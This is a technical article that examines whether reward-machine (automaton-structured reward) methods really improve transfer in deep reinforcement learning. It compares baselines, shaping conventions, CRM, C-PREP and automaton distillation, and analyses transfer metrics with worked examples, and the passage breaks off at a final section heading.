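# How far transfer gains from automaton-structured rewards hold up in deep reinforcement learning

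## Reward machines, flat rewards and the measurement of transfer

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that specifies the reward in a reinforcement-learning task. It splits the task into stages, moves between them when certain events occur in the environment, and gives reward as it moves. Researchers at the University of Toronto proposed the idea in 2018, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues tidied the definition and collected the associated learning methods in *Reward Machines* (2020). Later papers report that agents trained this way transfer what they learn to new tasks better than agents with a "flat" reward, one without visible stages. Much of the evidence comes from grid worlds of a few dozen to just over a hundred cells, with hand-written automata and an error-free event detector. Whether the gain would hold in larger and messier settings depends on what produced it, and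 finding that out requires knowing which flat agent was used for comparison and how the experimenters measured transfer.

### From rewards to automata

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment, takes an action $a$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and receives a numerical reward $r$. The standard model, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted return $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$. Q-learning does this by keeping an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate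 slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')$. A table can hold these estimates when there are few states. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, as in the deep Q-network (DQN).

A Markov reward depends only on the current transition. Many ordinary instructions call for rewards that also depend on earlier events. An agent told to "bring coffee to the office" should be rewarded at the office door only if it has already been to the coffee machine, and its position at the door does not indicate whether it has.

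A reward machine supplies the missing history. Its designer first fixes a set $P$ of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The machine then has a finite set $U$ of automaton states, an initial state $u_0$, a set $F$ of terminal states, a transition function and a reward function:

$$\delta_u : U \times 2^P \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}.$$

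Here $2^P$ is the set of all subsets of $P$, and each subset lists the propositions true at one moment. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. Their general version outputs a reward function instead of a number in each automaton state, which matters when the reward also depends on details such as the force a robot applies to its joints.

The labelling function $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^P$ connects the environment to the automaton, which does not refer to environment states. It returns the propositions that hold after each transition. In one step of the combined system, the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the labelling function returns $\sigma = L(s,a,s')$, the automaton moves from $u$ to $u' = \delta_u(u,\sigma)$, and the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$.

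This reward may depend on the past when defined over $S$ alone, but it is Markovian over the product state $(s,u)$. Any standard algorithm can therefore learn on product states, and one that converges to an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process also does so here. However, the product state space can be up to $|U|$ times as large as $S$. The rewards that can be expressed are also limited, because a finite automaton can distinguish histories only as far as a regular language can. It can represent "coffee, then office", "coffee and mail in either order", "never step on a decoration" and an endless patrol, but not an unbounded count of visits.

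### The coffee task, cell by cell

The office world is a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high, with walls, in which the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces a short run of the Coffee task, which gives a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. The agent starts at (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), returns to (4,6), and goes down through (4,5) to the office at (4,4). The automaton starts in $u_0$, moves to $u_1$ on the label "coffee", stays there while the agent crosses two unlabelled cells, and enters its accepting state on the label "office".

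The run passes through cell (4,6) twice. The correct move is left on the first visit and down on the second. A policy that takes only the cell as input has to treat both visits the same way. If it always goes left, the agent moves back and forth between (4,6) and the coffee machine forever, and if it always goes down, the agent reaches the office without coffee.

Randomising helps a little. Suppose the agent goes left at (4,6) with probability $p$ and down otherwise, keeps to the route everywhere else, and discounts at $\gamma = 0.9$. Its expected return is $\sum_{k \ge 1} p^k (1-p)\, 0.9^{2k+1}$, where $k$ counts the trips to the coffee machine. The best choice, $p \approx 0.70$, gives about 0.35. An agent whose policy also takes $u$ as input goes left in state $((4,6), u_0)$ and down in $((4,6), u_1)$, and gets a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. On some maps a memoryless agent could avoid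 the conflict by leaving the coffee machine through a different door, but the detour would take extra steps.

### Shaping the reward

The Coffee reward is sparse: the agent receives nothing until it has done everything right. Reward shaping adds payments for progress along the way. Careless payments can change which policy is best, since an agent that earns something for each visit to the coffee machine may do well to stay there. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids the problem. It assigns a potential $\Phi$ to every state and replaces the reward $r$ by

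$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s',u') - \Phi(s,u).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving $\gamma^T \Phi_T - \Phi_0$. If terminal states have potential zero, this equals $-\Phi_0$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the automaton alone, with no reference to the grid. They treat the automaton as a tiny decision problem in which the "action" is to pick the next label, and they repeat the update

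$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\sigma}\left[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\right]$$

until the values stop changing. For Coffee with $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives $v(u_1) = 1$ and $v(u_0) = 0.9$. They then set $\Phi = -v$. Each step before the coffee now pays 0.09 and each step after it pays 0.1, so the stage nearer the goal is the better-paid one. One side effect is awkward. In their version of the task, stepping on a decoration ends the episode in failure, and because all terminal states must share one potential, that failure brings a shaping payment of 0.9 or 1.0.

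*Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Azran, Danesh and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite sign, $\Phi = v$. On the same Coffee automaton, with terminal potential zero, every idle step would then be penalized by 0.09 or 0.1 instead of rewarded by that amount, and the final delivery would give a net reward of 0 instead of 2. On the four-step run above, the discounted shaping terms sum to $+0.9$ under one convention and $-0.9$ under the other, as the cancellation requires. Both conventions preserve the optimal policy, but they give a half-trained agent quite different experiences, so "with reward shaping" does not name one fixed treatment. Shaping also does not fix the problem at cell (4,6) for an agent that cannot see $u$, because the shaped rewards themselves depend on $u$.

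### The office world and the craft world

Coffee is one of four standard tasks in the office world. The others are delivering mail, patrolling locations A, B, C and D, and delivering both coffee and mail. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, all four forbid stepping on decorations. The world has eight propositions (coffee, mail, office, decoration and the four locations), and each is true exactly when the agent stands on a cell with that mark. The experimenter writes this lookup by hand, and it is always correct. The automaton for coffee and mail has four non-terminal states, so with 108 cells there are at most 432 product states, or 1,728 table entries with four actions. That is small enough for tabular Q-learning, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used in both of their grid worlds, with no neural network.

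*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) introduced the other common benchmark, a two-dimensional crafting game inspired by Minecraft. The agent collects raw materials and turns them into new objects at crafting stations. Some goals lie behind obstacles that require a tool, such as gold that the agent can reach only by crafting a bridge across water. Toro Icarte and colleagues encoded ten of the tasks as reward machines. The shortest tasks, such as making a plank, take two events (get wood, use the toolshed), and the longest, getting a gem, takes five. They removed unnecessary ordering constraints, so an agent making a bridge can collect iron and wood in either order, and they tested on ten randomly generated maps.

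Andreas and colleagues gave their learner a "sketch" for each task, which listed the subtask names in order. The learner had no detector to show when a subtask was complete, and it received a reward only at the end. The reward-machine version of the same game adds a labelling function that detects each event as it happens, which gives the agent much more information from the start.

Later papers use the name "craft world" for even more varied environments. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) uses a fixed-size grid with no obstacles except the outer walls, and the task is to visit objects a, b and c in sequence. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) has five propositions (wood, iron, toolshed, workbench and factory), and its algorithm took more than 1.2 million training steps to converge in the median run. Scores from two craft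 worlds are comparable only if the maps, tasks and labels match. Parac and colleagues observe that most methods assume a perfect detector for the labels, and Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) that real sensors cannot provide one.

### Four agents under one name

Papers call several different opponents "flat". They differ in what the policy takes as input, and a win over each supports a different conclusion.

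| Baseline | Input to the policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Environment state only | Q-learning on the grid position |
| Recurrent | History of observations, through a network with memory | Recurrent PPO in Parac and colleagues |
| Product-state | Environment state and automaton state, with undivided reward | Cross-product baseline in Toro Icarte and colleagues |
| Task-description | Environment state and a description of the task | "Joint" policy in Andreas and colleagues; context input in Azran and colleagues |

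On Coffee, cell (4,6) guarantees that the memoryless agent loses, however long it trains. Beating this agent shows that the task needs memory, which a single extra bit ("has coffee") could also have supplied. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* reports that plain Q-learning and its deep variant DDQN failed outright on the office and craft tasks. Any learner that sees only its position would fail on these tasks regardless of training. The handicap disappears when the environment state records progress. In most of their grids, Azran and colleagues include indicators for the destinations already visited, so an agent without the automaton state can still tell how much of the task it has completed.

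A recurrent network can in principle learn what to remember without being given an automaton. Parac and colleagues compare against Recurrent PPO, a policy-gradient method whose network carries information from step to step. Li and colleagues write that a recurrent policy over past observations and actions can solve the task, but may learn inefficiently because it doesn't use the known automaton. If an agent given the automaton outperforms a recurrent one, that suggests the automaton saves it the work of discovering which events matter and in what order. However, the automaton agent usually has the labels as well, while a network that sees raw positions has to discover that the coffee cell is special. Isolating the automaton's contribution would require giving the recurrent network the same labels.

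The product-state agent is a stronger baseline because it has the right memory and the same event detector, and it can represent an optimal policy. It lacks only a method that exploits the automaton's structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues' main such method is counterfactual experience. After each real transition from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm computes what the next automaton state and the reward would have been from every automaton state in $U$, and it learns from all of these. An agent that enters the office without coffee thereby learns how to reach the office, which it will need to do later. In the office world, this method clearly beat the product-state baseline over 60 runs.

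That result shows that structure helps beyond providing memory, at least in a table of this size. However, the gain is measured in environment steps. At each step, counterfactual experience performs one update per automaton state, while the baseline performs only one, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in experience and may be absent.

The product-state agent has a weakness in transfer that has little to do with its reward. The index $u_1$ may mean "has coffee" in one automaton and "has mail" in the next, so a network that learned the first meaning will wrongly apply it to the second task. A fair baseline for transfer therefore needs some description of the new task, which the task-description baseline has. How much an agent shows by beating this baseline depends on the quality of the description. Azran and colleagues test two kinds. Their "controllable" description contains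 everything needed to generate the task, such as the coordinates of each passenger and destination, a list of bits for the walls, or each passenger's place in the pick-up order. The other is a random index that identifies the task but contains no information about it. Beating the full description is evidence that the form of the automaton's information helps a network generalise, since both agents had the facts. Beating the random index shows much less, because a network can't infer anything about a new task from an index that wasn't in its training set.

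A baseline can be weak even when it receives an informative task description. Andreas and colleagues gave their joint policy the complete sketch as input. It completed 49% of the crafting tasks in multitask training but only 1% of the held-out ones, which they attributed to overfitting. A method could therefore beat this baseline by a wide margin on new tasks and still perform poorly on them.

### New task or new environment

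Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, define transfer as the use of knowledge from one or more source tasks to learn a target task faster than without it. By that definition, much of the published advantage of reward machines is not transfer, because counterfactual experience on a single task moves information between stages of that task. The multitask runs in the office world come closer to transfer, because an episode of fetching mail also updates the policy for fetching coffee. The advantage over the product-state baseline was also wider there than in single-task training, but the agent practised all four tasks throughout. Testing for transfer requires a task that the agent has not trained on, with performance measured either immediately (zero-shot) or after a little further training (few-shot).

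What counts as new also varies, since the task, the labels and the walls can each change separately. A new task in the old building, such as mail before coffee, changes the automaton ($U$, $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$) but not the walls or the labels. Moving the coffee machine changes the labelling function $L$ but not the Coffee automaton. New walls change the transition probabilities $p$. After a change of task, the agent can still reach the coffee machine, and only the order in which it uses its skills is new. After a change of walls, the order still works, but the agent has to learn its routes again, and the Coffee automaton contains no information about them. A method that handles one of these two changes well may therefore fail at the other.

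Azran and colleagues test all three changes on 6 by 6 grids: the order of the places to visit, the locations of passengers and destinations, and the number and position of walls. For the changes to locations and walls, their automata track which sector of the grid the agent occupies, so moving a wall can also change the automaton, though only at the level of sectors.

Measures of transfer also differ in whether they count the time spent training on source tasks. Taylor and Stone distinguish total-time accounting, which includes that time, from target-time accounting, which treats it as already spent and leaves it out. They found that most methods then in use had a human choose the source tasks, a setting that calls for total-time accounting, yet ignored the time spent training on them. Azran and colleagues train each agent for four million steps on the source tasks and then four million on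 the target tasks, and their measures cover only the second phase.

### Jumpstart, time to threshold and transfer ratio

Let $h_\pi(t)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ on the target tasks after $t$ steps of training there. Azran and colleagues estimate it from 50 episodes, once before target training and then at every 1% of it. Write $h_{\text{tr}}$ for the transferred agent and $h_{\text{new}}$ for an agent that starts from scratch on the target tasks. Their three measures are

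$$\text{Jumpstart} = h_{\text{tr}}(0),$$

$$\text{Time to threshold} = \min\{t : h_\pi(t) \ge \tau\} \text{ for a chosen level } \tau,$$

$$\text{Transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{AUC}(h_{\text{tr}}) - \text{AUC}(h_{\text{new}})}{\text{AUC}(h_{\text{new}})},$$

where AUC is the area under the learning curve, which they estimate as the average of its recorded values. A ratio of 0 means that transfer changed nothing overall. Below 0 the earlier training did harm, and at $-1$ the transferred agent earned nothing. Taylor and Stone, from whom the measures come, judge jumpstart against an untrained policy, whereas the formula here takes the raw score. In sparse tasks, where an untrained agent earns close to nothing, the two agree.

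The measures can give conflicting results. The learning curves below are invented for illustration, with returns from 0 to 1 and time in millions of steps.

| Invented agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Jumpstart | Time to 0.5 | Time to 0.8 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | – | 2 | 3 | – |
| Transferred A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | never | +0.25 |
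| Transferred B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 2 | 2 | +0.17 |

Agent A shows more benefit from transfer than agent B when measured by jumpstart and transfer ratio. Measured by time to a threshold of 0.8, A shows negative transfer, because it does not reach the threshold and the agent trained from scratch does. B has no jumpstart but reaches 0.8 a million steps earlier than the agent trained from scratch. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, B loses that lead, and A meets the threshold without any training on the target task. If B's four million steps of source training are counted, its time to 0.8 rises to six million steps, twice that of the agent trained from scratch.

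Because any single threshold is arbitrary, Azran and colleagues plot time against all thresholds and also report the area under that curve. This avoids choosing one threshold, but an agent that quickly reaches mediocre performance can then have the same area as one that masters the task late.

The transfer ratio needs the most care of the three. It depends on when the experiment stops. If the invented agents continued for five more evaluations at their final levels, A's ratio would fall from $+0.25$ to $-0.06$ with no change in what it learned. The ratio also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, as Taylor and Stone warn. Adding 1 to every return in the original table lowers A's ratio to 0.08. Finally, the ratio's denominator is the performance of the same method trained from scratch, so a method that learns well without transfer can get a low ratio. An automaton-based agent that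 averages 0.90 after transfer and 0.85 without it has a ratio of only 0.06, well below A's, though it outperforms A throughout. A method that hardly learns from scratch can get a high ratio for the same reason. In one of Azran and colleagues' ordered-navigation comparisons, the agent trained from scratch scored zero on every seed, so the transfer ratio was infinite.

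## Transferring values and next steps computed on the automaton

A network trained on one task stores much that is useless in the next, such as a route around a wall that has since moved. The automaton is easier to transfer because it is small enough to solve exactly and its labels can keep their meaning from task to task. C-PREP (Azran et al., AAAI 2024) solves the automaton of each new task and shows the agent which event to bring about next. Automaton distillation assigns a value to each transition of the automaton and uses these values to start off a new learner. Most of the evidence for both methods comes from small grids. Planning on the automaton is also inherently limited because the plan contains no information about how far apart the events are.

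### Planning without a map

Value iteration, the update behind the shaping potential, treats the automaton as a small deterministic decision problem in which the planner can make any label occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues use an automaton for the office task of delivering both coffee and mail. The agent starts in $u_0$ with nothing, moves to $u_1$ with coffee or to $u_2$ with mail, reaches $u_3$ with both, and earns a reward of 1 at the office. With all values initially zero and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first sweep gives $v(u_3) = 1$, the second gives $v(u_1) = v(u_2) = 0.9$, and the third gives $v(u_0) = 0.81$, after which the values stop changing.

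The solution's values can serve as the potential for reward shaping, and the label that attains the maximum in each state is the best next event. That label is "office" in $u_3$, "mail" in $u_1$ and "coffee" in $u_2$. In $u_0$, "coffee" and "mail" tie. They would tie even if the coffee machine were two steps away and the mail room twenty, because every transition counts as one step.

Planning time doesn't depend on the size of the environment. One sweep covers every pairing of an automaton state with a set of propositions, or $4 \times 2^8 = 1{,}024$ combinations here. Each added proposition doubles that number, so planning is slow when there are many propositions.

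### Counterfactual experience

Counterfactual experience for reward machines (CRM) exploits the automaton without planning on it. For a real transition from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with labels $\sigma$, it gives the learning algorithm one experience for every automaton state:

$$\{(s, \bar u, a, \delta_r(\bar u, \sigma), s', \delta_u(\bar u, \sigma)) : \bar u \in U\}.$$

In the Coffee task, an agent without coffee might step down from (4,5) to the office at (4,4). The real experience leaves the automaton in $u_0$ and gives no reward. The synthetic experience starts in $u_1$, ends in the accepting state and gives a reward of 1, so the estimate for stepping down from (4,5) with coffee rises towards 1 before the agent has found the coffee machine. The next time the agent moves from (4,6) to (4,5), still without coffee, the update for $u_1$ passes 0.9 times that estimate back to (4,6).

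The synthetic experiences are as reliable as the real one. Where the agent ends up does not depend on $u$, so each experience has the probability it would have had if the agent had really been at that stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to show that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The learner must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. DQN is off-policy, and the programmer adds the synthetic experiences to its replay buffer, the store of past transitions that it samples for training. The 2018 version, called Q-learning for reward machines, kept a separate value function for each automaton state. With tabular Q-learning, the two versions make identical updates. With neural networks, CRM is simpler because it needs only one network, and it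 did slightly better in Toro Icarte and colleagues' deep experiments.

Some synthetic experiences may describe impossible situations. For example, if the environment state includes an inventory, an agent holding the key is never at the stage "no key yet". Updates for these combinations of state and stage do no harm in a table, but they take up room in a replay buffer and use capacity in a network.

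CRM shares experience between the states of one automaton but does not transfer it to a different automaton. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) combines counterfactual updates with transfer between automata, for an agent that revises its automaton as it learns. Each state of the new automaton starts with the Q-values of a state of the old one. Tabular Q-learning converges from any starting values, so a poor match lengthens training but does not change the agent's final policy.

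### The next transition as an input

In C-PREP (contextual pre-planning), Azran and colleagues assume a generator that turns each task's context into an automaton. The context is whatever distinguishes one task from another, such as the passengers' locations. At the start of an episode, C-PREP builds the automaton for the current context and solves it by value iteration. At every step it looks up the current automaton state, picks an optimal label (at random if several tie) and adds that label to the agent's observation. It also uses the values from value iteration to shape the reward.

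All tasks use the same set of labels, so unlike a state index, a label such as "passenger picked up" means the same thing in every task. A network that learned to act on a label during source training can therefore act on it in a new task.

Azran and colleagues tested this on their 6 by 6 grids with a DQN that has two hidden layers of 64 units. The agent receives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They used four environments:

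- **Grid navigation:** reach one destination.
- **Multiple points of interest:** visit several places in any order.
- **Pick-up and drop-off:** collect passengers and take them to their destinations.
- **Ordered navigation:** visit several places in a prescribed order.

In ordered navigation, only the order changes between tasks. Each of the other environments has two versions, one with changing locations and one with changing walls, which makes seven settings. The source and target tasks never overlap. The agent trains on 100 source tasks and transfers to 200 target tasks when locations change, and on 250 and 500 when walls change. Grid navigation with changing locations has only 36 possible tasks, so it uses 8 source tasks and 16 target tasks. Azran and colleagues ran every configuration with five random seeds and report interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter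 of results. They tuned the DQN for the baseline, the agent with context alone, and reused its settings everywhere, which if anything favours the baseline.

The table shows results for pick-up and drop-off with changing locations. "Context" is the full description of the task. The "last label" is the set of propositions that are currently true, an idea from earlier work on reward machines by Camacho and colleagues. Values after ± are standard deviations.

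| Agent | Area under time-to-threshold curve (lower is better) | Jumpstart | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context alone | 97.39 ± 1.57 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | −1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Context, shaping | 95.18 ± 3.98 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | −0.99 ± 0.21 |
| Context, shaping, last label | 37.58 ± 23.38 | 0.34 ± 0.20 | −0.14 ± 0.38 |
| Context, C-PREP (shaping, next label) | 21.68 ± 6.55 | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
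| C-PREP without context | 88.35 ± 1.59 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.05 ± 0.12 |

The worst possible area appears to be 98.04, because that score recurs with zero spread where agents earned nothing. The agent with context alone therefore learned almost nothing on the target tasks in four million steps, although its input contained everything needed to generate them. Shaping alone barely helped, and adding the next label without shaping did not help either (area 95.42). Combining the two brought the area down to 21.68.

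A plausible reason is that the shaped reward depends on the automaton state, so an agent that cannot see that state, or anything that stands in for it, will find the extra rewards hard to predict. With the label alone, the reward is as sparse as before, because the agent can see which event comes next but gets no reward for bringing it about until the whole task is complete.

The last label accounts for most of the improvement, reducing the area from 95.18 to 37.58. In these automata, it shows which part of the grid the agent is in and whether it has picked up or dropped off the passenger. Azran and colleagues' description of the observation mentions passengers already dropped off but not passengers on board. If the observation does omit passengers on board, part of the label's benefit comes from giving the agent memory. Combining the last label with C-PREP reduced the area further, to 17.07.

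### How large the gain is, and over what

Azran and colleagues claim in their introduction that C-PREP improves time to threshold by between 22.84% and 42.31% on the most complex tasks. Both figures come from pick-up and drop-off and compare C-PREP with the agent with shaping and the last label, which is itself a reward-machine method. The area falls from 37.58 to 21.68 (42.31%) with changing locations and from 37.52 to 28.95 (22.84%) with changing walls. Compared with context alone, the reduction is 78% for locations and 66% for walls.

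C-PREP's gains over the other reward-machine method are small relative to the variation between runs. For locations, the gap is 15.90, with standard deviations of 23.38 and 6.55. For walls, it is 8.57, about a third of either standard deviation (25.46 and 24.15). With five runs per method, the gaps are about 1.5 standard errors for locations and 0.5 for walls, using rough standard errors of 10.9 and 15.7. These aggregate figures suggest that using the next label works better than using the last label for locations, but they don't establish an advantage for walls. Azran and colleagues used the same five seeds throughout, so a seed-by-seed comparison might be more precise. The gap of 75.7 between C-PREP and context alone is far too large to be explained by this variation between runs.

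The text of the paper reports jumpstart gains of 11.86% with changing walls and 36.5% with changing locations, but the two figures are swapped. In the table of results, jumpstart rises from 0.34 to 0.38 (about 12%) with changing locations and from 0.38 to 0.52 (about 37%) with changing walls. These differences are also smaller than the standard deviations.

The transfer ratios tell a less flattering story about all the methods:

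| Setting | Context alone | Context, shaping | Context, shaping, last label | Context, C-PREP | C-PREP without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, locations | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Grid navigation, walls | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Points of interest, locations | −0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Points of interest, walls | −0.85 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
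| Pick-up and drop-off, locations | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Pick-up and drop-off, walls | −0.94 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ordered navigation | 0.00 | 2.04 | −0.87 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Twelve of the 35 entries are negative, and C-PREP with context is the only agent with a positive ratio in every row. The ratio of 2.04 for shaping in ordered navigation means little, because the agent trained from scratch scored close to zero there and the standard deviation is 6.94.

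In pick-up and drop-off with changing locations, C-PREP's ratio of 0.14 means that source training raised the agent's average return by 14% over C-PREP trained directly on the target tasks, a modest transfer gain in the strict sense. The ratio of −1.00 for context alone means that source training eliminated all the gains the same network could have made by learning from scratch. Much of C-PREP's lead after transfer therefore comes from avoiding such a loss.

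Doubling the number of source tasks in the same setting narrowed the difference in area between the last-label agent and C-PREP from 15.90 to 1.26. The area fell to 12.96 for the last-label agent and 11.70 for C-PREP, while the agent with context alone improved only to 94.12. Azran and colleagues read the narrower gap as a sign that C-PREP needs fewer source tasks. It also means there is less reason to compute the next label when training tasks are easy to generate.

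C-PREP offers no advantage on the easiest problem, grid navigation with changing locations. Its area of 6.42 is about the same as the last-label agent's 6.21, and its jumpstart of 0.05 is well below the 0.28 from context alone.

Ordered navigation is the clearest success. C-PREP without context reached an area of 22.54 and a jumpstart of 0.75, while every agent without the next label had an area above 95 and no jumpstart. Only the order of the places changes here, so a network that has learned to reach each place on command can follow any order. Adding the full context made C-PREP worse, with an area of 32.93 and a jumpstart of 0.14. Azran and colleagues suspect that the context repeats what the labels already provide. They report an improvement of more than 300% over the next best method, apparently dividing by C-PREP's own score. Calculated the same way as the 42.31%, the improvement is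 a 76% reduction in area.

Azran and colleagues also replaced the context with their uninformative random index. C-PREP then scored 58.97 in pick-up and drop-off with changing locations, against 96.75 for the last-label agent, but neither agent had any jumpstart. Across these experiments, training from scratch beat transfer in 60% of runs. With the index as input and changing walls, the agents that received labels did markedly better on target tasks early in source training than later, which remains unexplained. The network seems to learn something transferable in the first million steps or so and then lose it as it overfits.

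### When several tasks share one automaton

C-PREP can help only to the extent that different tasks have different automata. Azran and colleagues give the example of a household robot that learns to make coffee in a mug and must then use a glass. If the vocabulary has a single symbol, "cup", for both vessels, the two tasks have the same automaton, and the next label cannot indicate which vessel to use.

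The problem is severe in the grids with changing locations. To tell all tasks apart, the automaton would need a symbol for every cell and a state for every combination of cell and passenger status (waiting, picked up or delivered). It would then be about as large as the environment's own decision process, so planning on it would save nothing. Azran and colleagues therefore grouped neighbouring cells into sectors. Their automata distinguish about 25% of the tasks in grid navigation and about 6% in the environments with several points of interest or passengers. These figures are consistent with nine sectors of four cells each, which would distinguish 9 of 36 values (25%) for one location and $0.25^2$ (6.25%) of the combinations for a pair.

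A label such as "enter sector 3" brings the agent near the passenger but does not indicate which of the four cells to search, so the agent also needs the context. Without context, C-PREP's area rose from 21.68 to 88.35 in pick-up and drop-off, and from 6.42 to 42.15 in grid navigation with changing locations. Across the environments with sectors, C-PREP without context reached at most half the performance level it reached with context. A coarse automaton therefore cannot replace a description of the task, and a finer one is larger, so planning on it takes more computation.

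### Automaton distillation

C-PREP transfers network weights, which requires the old and new tasks to have the same observations and actions. *Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues, 2023) transfers only a short list of numbers, one for each transition of the automaton. The student can therefore operate in a larger grid than the teacher, or even in a continuous space. But both must have the same objective, and so the same automaton, which means the method can transfer a task to a new environment but can't help with a new task.

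In the dynamic version, a teacher first learns the task with a DQN in a small environment. Its replay buffer contains many transitions, each with an automaton state $\omega$ and a label $\sigma$. For every pair $(\omega, \sigma)$, the algorithm averages the teacher's Q-values over all the transitions in the buffer that belong to it. The student then learns towards a mixed target:

$$Q' = \beta\, Q^{\text{avg}}_{\text{teacher}}(\omega, \sigma) + (1 - \beta)\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{student}}(s', a')\right], \qquad \beta = 0.999^{\,n(\omega,\sigma)}.$$

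Here $n(\omega,\sigma)$ is the number of times the student has sampled that transition during training. The teacher's weight starts at 1 and falls to one half after about 693 samples and one tenth after about 2,300. In a hypothetical case where the teacher's average is 70 and the student's own estimate is 2, the target starts at 70, falls to 36 after 693 samples and is below 9 after 2,302.

Because the count refers to samples from the buffer, the teacher's influence fades much faster for common pairs than for rare ones. Most steps in a grid trigger no event. If nearly all the transitions in each batch of 32 belong to one such uneventful pair, the weight for that pair would halve in about 22 updates. A rare event such as finding the key keeps its teacher value far longer, which is useful because the student has little experience of that event to learn from.

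All positions in which the agent carries wood and nothing happens share one average, however far away the factory is. The student learns from these averages that reaching the factory with wood is valuable, but it has to find the way there itself.

The static version needs no teacher, because it replaces the teacher's averages with values computed by running Q-learning on the automaton alone. For both versions, Singireddy and colleagues prove that the tabular algorithm converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions on the learning rate, as long as $\beta$ goes to zero. Under these conditions, a bad teacher can slow a tabular student but cannot stop it from eventually learning the optimal values. The proof does not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

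Those experiments use three games. In Blind Craftsman, the agent turns wood into three tools and goes home. In Dungeon Quest, it needs a key to get a sword from a chest, and needs both the sword and a shield to defeat a dragon. In Diamond Mine, it can either mine a diamond or collect gold. The agent earns 1 per item and 100 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per step. The teacher trained on a random 7 by 7 grid and the student on an independently generated 10 by 10 grid. Over 20 trials per game, the students with distilled values learned faster than memoryless Q-learning, product-state Q-learning and CRM, and did so again in a version of Blind Craftsman with added obstacles.

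The results are shown only as learning curves, so there is no published figure for the size of the gain. The dynamic student also learned from a teacher that had trained for up to two million steps, while the CRM agent started from scratch. Counting only the student's training shows whether an existing teacher is useful, but not whether training one is worthwhile.

In the continuous test, the student moves in a 7 cm by 7 cm arena and collects an object by coming within 0.4 cm of it. It learns with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Distillation from the grid-world teacher made learning substantially faster than TD3 from scratch in all three games. The comparison omits static distillation, CRM and reward shaping, although all three work with off-policy learners like TD3. The result therefore supports the claim that values from a grid can help in a continuous space, but does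 not show whether they help more than values computed from the automaton without a teacher. Singireddy and colleagues also slowed the updates of the student's policy network for the first 20,000 steps to stabilise the use of the teacher's values, which may have contributed to the difference.

Later papers kept the averages. *RLAF* (2025) uses the same fading mixture. *LANTERN* (2026) describes distillation as an extra reward that the student earns each time it makes a transition, in proportion to the teacher's average for that transition. This reward is not potential-based, so the guarantee that optimal policies stay optimal does not apply.

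Alinejad, Wang and Atia (2026) gave the extra-reward form a harder test in *CADENT*, using it as a baseline on grids of 25 by 25 and 20 by 20 cells, a mountain-car task with parts to collect, and a warehouse task in which the teacher's layout measured 6 by 8 and the student's 10 by 12. Their method adds the teacher's preferences among actions and relies on the student's own estimates once these are stable. On the mountain-car task, it reached the optimal path length by episode 400, whereas distillation alone needed more than 700 episodes. On the 25 by 25 grid, the student learned more slowly with either automaton values or action preferences alone than with both. These results are averages over five runs with a tabular update rule, and Alinejad and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

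### Two transitions against three

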